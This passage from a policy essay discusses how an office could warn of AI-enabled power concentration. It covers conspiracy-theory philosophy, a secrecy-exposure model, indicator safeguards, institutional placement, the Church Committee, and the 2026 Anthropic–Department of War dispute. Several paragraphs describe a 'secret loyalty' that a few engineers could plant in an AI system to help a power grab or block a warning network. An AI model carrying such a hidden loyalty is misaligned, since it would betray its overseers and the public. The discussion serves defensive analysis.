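The warning was still probably wrong at 7%. Presidents everywhere appoint friends, and South Korea's constitution lets a majority in parliament end martial law, which made a declaration look pointless. But 7% was well above the level that justifies an audit. Parliament could have pressed the three commanders about the meeting and asked how they would respond to an order to close the chamber. In September, Kim and other opposition politicians proposed a bill to make martial law harder to impose, but it had not passed by December.

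These ratios are easy to choose now that everybody knows the result. People also remember the 2024 warning because it came true, and have forgotten many similar accusations by opposition parties in other countries. Analysts who want to know how reliable such warnings are would have to collect the forgotten ones too.

### Are conspiracy theories unreasonable in themselves?

The philosopher Brian Keeley, in *Of Conspiracy Theories* (1999), looked for a feature that would show in advance which conspiracy theories to reject, and did not find one. Some conspiracies are real, and conspiracy theorists are right that official accounts leave facts unexplained. Keeley thought the problem with such theories develops over time. When an inquiry finds nothing, a believer has to add the investigators to the plot, and then the journalists and judges who accepted their findings. Eventually the believer has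 to distrust so many people and institutions that hardly any grounds remain for believing anything.

M R. X. Dentith, in *The Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories* (2014), defines a conspiracy theory as an explanation that cites a conspiracy as a main cause. The accepted account of the 11 September 2001 attacks counts as one, because the hijackers planned them in secret. Dentith argues that the label is therefore no reason to doubt a theory, and that people should judge each one on its evidence, a position called particularism. A particularist can also answer Keeley that a cover-up needs fewer liars than it seems to, since most officials who repeat a false account believe it.

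Dentith's rule is better for deciding whether to look at a warning. If the South Korean parliament had followed it, members would not have accepted "that is a conspiracy theory" as a reply. Keeley's test is more useful once an office has investigated and must decide whether to continue. Analysts can keep a list of everyone who would have to be lying for their suspicion to be true. If the list grows after every inquiry but the evidence does not, they should stop.

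### How long can a secret last?

The number of people who would have to keep quiet is also the subject of a mathematical model. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, assumed that each participant has the same small chance, *p*, of exposing the secret in a year. With *N* participants, the probability of exposure within *t* years is:

L = 1 − e^(−*t* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

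The inner part, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is the chance that at least one of the *N* people gives the secret away in a year. Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, faulty forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men with syphilis untreated. The lowest estimate was about four in a million. A moon landing hoax involving NASA's 411,000 workers would have had a 95% chance of exposure in less than four years. The risk stays below 5% only if a five-year plot has at most about 2,500 participants, or a hundred-year plot at most 125.

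The model has serious weaknesses. All three of its cases are secrets that came out, so it leaves out those that lasted. Grimes counted about 30,000 people for the surveillance programme, roughly the agency's whole staff, although far fewer knew about it. If the true number was 300, the estimate of *p* from that case would be a hundred times higher. The Tuskegee doctors published their results in medical journals, so it is debatable whether they were keeping a secret. The formula also caps the yearly rate of exposure at one, so even a plot with a billion participants would take three years to reach a 95% chance of discovery.

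The model is still useful for showing how replacing participants with AI affects the risk of exposure. For small groups, that risk is almost proportional to the number of people. If AI systems did the work of all but 25 members of a group of 2,500, the time needed to reach a 5% risk would rise from five years to about 500. The exact figure is unreliable, partly because the AI systems' logs could leak too.

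One of the best arguments against grand conspiracy theories has been that too many people would have to know. That argument still works against a moon hoax in 1969, but it will be weak against a secret loyalty that a handful of engineers could plant in an AI system. Losing an argument against a theory is not evidence for the theory, however. An analyst who can no longer rule out a plot by the number of people it would need has to go back to the base rate and look for other evidence.

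### Safeguards for choosing indicators

The simplest protection is to fix the indicators and their thresholds before looking at any suspect. When an office needs to add an indicator, it should date the addition and apply it only to later events. It should also make the thresholds stricter as the list grows. If the list grew from 14 indicators to 40, the office would have to cut each indicator's monthly chance of a false signal from 1% to about 0.35% to keep the chance of any false signal that month at 13%.

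The office should apply the same list to every actor of the same kind, including the governments and companies its staff admire. To help with this, one person can replace the names of the leader, party, company and country with codes before others judge the evidence. Reviewers will still recognise famous cases, so the office should ask them to guess whom they are reading about and then give less weight to the judgments of those who guess correctly.

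Control cases show how often a sign appears when nothing is wrong. Suppose an office mixes the file on a suspected company with files on 20 similar companies that nobody suspects. If reviewers rate the suspected company as the most worrying of the 21, that is mildly informative, because it would happen by chance about 5% of the time. If six of the 20 unsuspected companies also show a particular sign, the sign occurs in roughly 30% of innocent cases, so its likelihood ratio cannot be much above three, however sinister it looks. A few of the control companies might be guilty, but probably not enough to change the result much.

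Each indicator also needs a written statement of which findings would be evidence against an attempt to concentrate power, as complete logs would have been in the invented country. An analyst who cannot name any such finding should not use the indicator. The statement also makes it harder to reinterpret a clean result as a clever deception, as Angleton might have done.

Finally, a suspicion should have an end date. RYaN had none, and its monthly reports continued until at least April 1989. A September 1987 report described the coming elimination of a whole class of nuclear missiles under a title about signs of "a sudden nuclear missile attack". The KGB's last chairman said that RYaN had come to consist of regular reports that some country would not bomb the Soviet Union in the next few days.

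An expiry date works best if a quiet period changes the estimate. Suppose an office puts the chance of an attempt at 17%. It expects another indication within six months 60% of the time if there is an attempt, and 5% of the time if there isn't. If six months pass without one, the likelihood ratio is 40 to 95, or about 0.42, and the estimate falls to 8%. After another six quiet months it falls to about 3.5%. The office can then close the file and tell anyone it questioned that it has done so.

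## Who issues the warning when the suspect may be in charge

When an intelligence service sees a foreign army preparing to attack, it warns the head of government, who wants the attack stopped. A warning about AI-enabled power concentration may be about that same person. Forethought thinks the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Heads of state and military officials are usually among the first to receive warnings, and a government may depend on an AI company for the systems it would use to check whether a warning is correct.

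A guilty leader who receives the warning learns how much the analysts know, and can reassign them or hide the remaining evidence. Even an innocent leader may see the warning as disloyal and reassign the analysts. A country therefore has to decide who issues and receives warnings before it suspects anyone.

### Where to put a warning office

Stead and Hobbs note that relatively few organisations work on assessing or managing this risk, so a country would probably have to give the job of issuing warnings to an existing body with other duties.

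| Home | Access | Independence | Legal power | How a suspect could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence agency | Best on secret programmes | Low, because it reports to the head of government | Strong, but mainly against foreign targets | Replace the director |
| Legislature's office | Good on spending and contracts, weaker on secret programmes | High, unless the leader controls the legislature | Can demand records from government agencies | Win a loyal majority or cut the budget |
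| AI safety institute | Good on models that companies share | Low, because it belongs to a ministry | Usually little | Change its staff or its mandate |
| Independent research body | Public evidence, and whatever companies choose to show | High towards government, lower towards funders | None | Withdraw access or money |
| Network of several | All of the above | High if different people appoint the members | Whatever its members have | Capture several members at once |

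American intelligence agencies would be a poor choice for watching a president, because the president can dismiss the director of national intelligence at any time. The director of the FBI has a ten-year term, but presidents of both parties have dismissed one early. Legal limits on dismissal may not protect officials either. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the watchdogs inside federal departments, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

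The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, is better protected. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and the president alone cannot remove them. But the office has much stronger rights to obtain records from agencies than from private companies. Forethought recommends building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. Congress once had an Office of Technology Assessment but closed it in 1995 by ending its funding.

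The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test advanced models, so they have many of the right skills. Both belong to government departments whose heads a president or prime minister can dismiss. They could plausibly warn a government about a company, but expecting them to warn the public about their own government is unrealistic. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, does not answer to a minister, but it needs companies' permission to access their unreleased models. A state office such as New York's does not answer to the president, but New York's AI law excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

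No single institution is well placed to watch every suspect. An intelligence agency can watch a foreign autocracy, a safety institute can watch companies, and an office of the legislature is the best of the five options for watching the head of government. If the danger is an alliance between a leader and a company, at least two of these institutions need to share information.

A network also needs a rule for how many members must agree. Suppose three bodies each have a 70% chance of reporting a real attempt and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, independently of one another.

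| Members needed for a warning | Real attempts reported | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 97% | 27% |
| At least two | 78% | 3% |
| All three | 34% | 0.1% |

A sensible compromise is to let any one of the three bodies question the government or company concerned, but to require two to agree before issuing a formal warning. The figures are too favourable if one leader appoints the heads of all three bodies, or if all three analyse their evidence with the same company's AI. A secret loyalty in that AI could prevent the whole network from issuing a warning.

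Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that others, such as oversight by another branch of government, are beyond one person's control. It adds that even powerful leaders have a reason to support protections now, since they don't know who will be in a position to seize power later.

### What the Church Committee found

A warning office that watches its own country's politicians could itself become a danger to democracy. In 1975 and 1976, the US Senate's Church Committee investigated decades of domestic spying. Its report, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), found that agencies had investigated many people who were not suspected of a crime, and had regularly collected personal and political information that served no legitimate purpose.

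FBI headquarters alone held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and the CIA opened and photographed nearly a quarter of a million letters. At one point the FBI had a list of at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency. It investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, a civil rights organisation, for over 25 years to see whether communists had influenced it. A report in the first year had found that the group tended to avoid communists. The FBI also tried to disrupt lawful groups and ruin their leaders' reputations, most notoriously Martin Luther King's. Administrations of both parties, from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's, accepted or requested political intelligence.

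The FBI's domestic intelligence work produced very little warning. Between 1960 and 1974 the FBI conducted more than 500,000 investigations of supposed subversives, but the government prosecuted no person or group for planning or advocating the overthrow of the government. Congress's auditors estimated that only about 2% of the FBI's domestic intelligence investigations of individuals in 1974 gave it advance knowledge of any activity, legal or illegal.

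Most of these abuses began with a person or group and then looked for a threat. A warning office can instead start by watching capabilities, rules and institutions. Without opening a file on anyone, it can ask who can command the autonomous weapons near the capital, or how many offices must approve a change to the tax authority's AI. If the answers suggest a crime has occurred, the office should pass them to a prosecutor, who needs a court's permission to search.

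The office should also use public evidence wherever it can. Anybody can check a budget, a contract or a gazette notice, so a government would find it harder to dismiss the warning as a smear, and the office would have no secret file to misuse. For evidence that isn't public, an auditor's open request for logs is safer than an informant, though slower. The law should bar the office from all covert action and make it delete personal information when it closes a case. With these limits, the office will miss some real plots, especially those that only a few people know about, but the FBI's record suggests that unrestricted spying would not have found many of them either.

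### Why leaders ignore warnings

Even an independent office can write a warning that goes unused because its wording is vague. In 1951 American analysts reported that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked them what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

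A precise warning can also fail if it comes without a request for action. On 6 August 2001, the president's daily intelligence briefing included an item on Osama bin Laden's wish to attack inside the United States. The item mentioned about 70 related FBI investigations but contained no request for a decision. The 9/11 Commission later found that domestic agencies had never mobilised against the threat because they had neither direction nor a plan.

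Proctor says a warning should be an explicit message that persuades its readers, and that it must reach people with both the authority and the responsibility to act. These principles come from the literature on warning and from consultations with practitioners, so they are better evidence of what experienced officers believe than of which messages work. Persuasion also carries a risk in domestic politics that military warning officers seldom face, because an office that campaigns for its conclusions will look partisan.

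The office can persuade through the content of the warning, by naming who has to act and explaining why waiting would be harmful, without alarming adjectives. For example, it could write: "The audit committee should decide by 1 March whether to require a second approval for changes to the system's instructions. On that date the last staff able to run tax collection by hand will leave." A vaguer warning, such as "There are growing concerns about the tax authority's AI," gives a legislator nothing to do.

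Gradual change is harder to deal with because no date stands out. *Fracturing Authoritarian Coalitions* (2026), Perry World House's introduction to the results of a workshop of democracy scholars at the University of Pennsylvania, describes modern democratic decline as a series of "gradual, ambiguous shifts" that often confound early detection and hinder a coordinated response. Legislators can always wait for the next shift to make things clearer.

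A legislature can solve part of this problem by deciding in advance what will trigger a vote. For example, if the number of offices needed to change an important AI system's instructions falls to one, it could require a committee to vote on the matter within 30 days. The vote would take place even if that number had fallen through five small changes over three years.

The workshop's experts also concluded that movements opposing an authoritarian leader have to break up the leader's coalition. This is a reason to send warnings to members of the governing party as well as the opposition, since the leader can usually ignore people whose votes he or she doesn't need. But breaking up the coalition is a job for politicians, and a warning office that tried to do it would lose the trust of the governing party's members, who are the readers it most needs.

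### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over the use of its AI model, Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

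The Department of War (2026) had made its position general policy in a January memorandum, which said the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The supply chain risk label is meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage military systems.

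In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, refused to let the department use the company's AI for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. But the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and Amodei argued that AI could now assemble these records into a picture of anybody's life, and that the law had not caught up with this ability. He also argued that current AI was too unreliable to select and attack targets without people.

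On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. Hegseth announced the designation, saying Anthropic's true objective was "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

| Event | Anthropic's reading | The government's reading |
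|---|---|---|
| The demand for "any lawful use" | It removes safeguards that the law does not yet provide | The law and elected leaders set the limits, and a supplier should not add its own |
| Anthropic's refusal | It keeps AI out of two uses that are unsafe or undemocratic | Unelected executives want control over the armed forces |
| The designation | It punishes a company for its views and threatens others | It protects the military from a supplier it cannot trust |

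So each side regards its own conduct as legitimate and the other's as a dangerous claim to power. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute "a warning shot" for how these risks will appear in future, but it could equally be a warning about a company that has become too important to refuse.

The courts have not settled the matter. In August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that in September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor who openly enforces its own restrictions is not the kind of supply chain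 risk the law covers. The two cases concern different statutes, so both rulings stand for now. On 13 October the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

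A warning office would have learned little from the original disagreement, because most military customers would prefer a product without restrictions, whatever their intentions, and a cautious company and a power-hungry one might both insist on keeping some. Later evidence is more useful. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot see the department's requests to Claude, or change or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Both facts are evidence against a bid by Anthropic to control military operations. But a senior defence official, Emil Michael, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December that the department call them in real time for permission to make exceptions. That would have given the company a say in some operations.

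The evidence about the government is mixed too. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract with the comment "I think we are very close here". The court found this hard to reconcile with a belief that the company was a hostile threat. Hard bargaining explains the email more easily, and officials can bargain hard without planning to concentrate power. The January memorandum weakened internal checks by creating a board that can waive non-statutory requirements. But it also required systems whose AI components the department can easily replace, which makes dependence on one supplier less likely.

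None of this would justify telling the public that either side was attempting to seize power, but the office could still record that conditions had changed. If the government can exclude a supplier from all federal work for refusing a particular use, fewer suppliers will refuse, and the law becomes the only remaining limit. The office could then ask Congress, without accusing anyone, to decide whether agencies may use AI to analyse records they have bought without a warrant.

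The dispute also shows why the office should be outside the executive branch. The General Services Administration and the Office of Personnel Management began cutting off Claude on the day of the president's order. A federal AI safety institute would have had to obey the same order while judging whether it was justified.

### From an indication to a public record

Under the law that Hegseth cited, the secretary must consult officials, find in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify congressional committees before excluding a supplier. The district court found that the memorandum giving the department's reasons was dated 2 March, three days after the announcement, and that the record did not show which milder measures the department had considered. Anthropic had 30 days to appeal, but the exclusion had already taken effect. The D.C. Circuit rejected the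 company's due process claim in the parallel case, so judges disagree about what the law requires. A warning office should hold itself to a stricter standard regardless, because many of the people it questions will be innocent.

In the invented country, a procedure agreed beforehand could begin in month 14, when the gazette announces that the leader's private office will write the AI systems' instructions.

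| Day | Step | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Report the gazette notice | Parliamentary clerk |
| 3 | Confirm that no other office has to consent to changes, which meets the threshold for indicator 4, and require the private office to preserve its records | Two analysts in parliament's warning office |
| 5 | Send the private office the finding, the evidence and a list of questions | Head of the warning office |
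| 15 | Reply | Private office |
| 20 | Deliver the warning, with a probability, a requested decision and the full reply | Head of the warning office, to the audit committee's chair and its senior member from the other side |
| 34 | Vote on a response, such as an audit or a second approval for changes | Audit committee |
| 41 | Publish the finding, the reply and each member's vote | Warning office |

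The letter on day 5 describes a change in the rules and does not accuse the leader. It asks why the civil service board lost its authority, who can now change the instructions, and whether government lawyers can block an illegal instruction. A good answer could end the case before a warning goes out. If the case continues, the committee reads the reply in the private office's own words, because the people who raised the suspicion might weaken the reply if they summarized it.

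The procedure takes about six weeks, which leaves more than 14 months for the response if month 30 is too late to act. A faster threat would need a shorter procedure. The committee could order a temporary measure at once, and the accused would have 48 hours to reply. If early notice might lead someone to destroy evidence, a judge could let the auditor copy the logs first.

Some recipients will have conflicts of interest, so the rules should name two substitutes for every recipient and exclude anyone whose conduct is in question. If the suspect is a company, the warning can also go to its regulator, unless the evidence suggests the government is working with the company.

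If the committee does not vote by the deadline on day 34, the warning should go automatically to the whole parliament, and the public record should show the missed vote. The record should leave out sources' names and the questions used in secret tests. If a later audit finds nothing wrong, the office should publish that result as prominently as the original finding.

A leader who controls parliament could win every vote, so the law should require the office to give a court a copy of the file on day 3 and allow the office to publish on day 41 without anyone's permission. If the leader closed the office on day 40, judges, voters and members of the governing party would still have the evidence.
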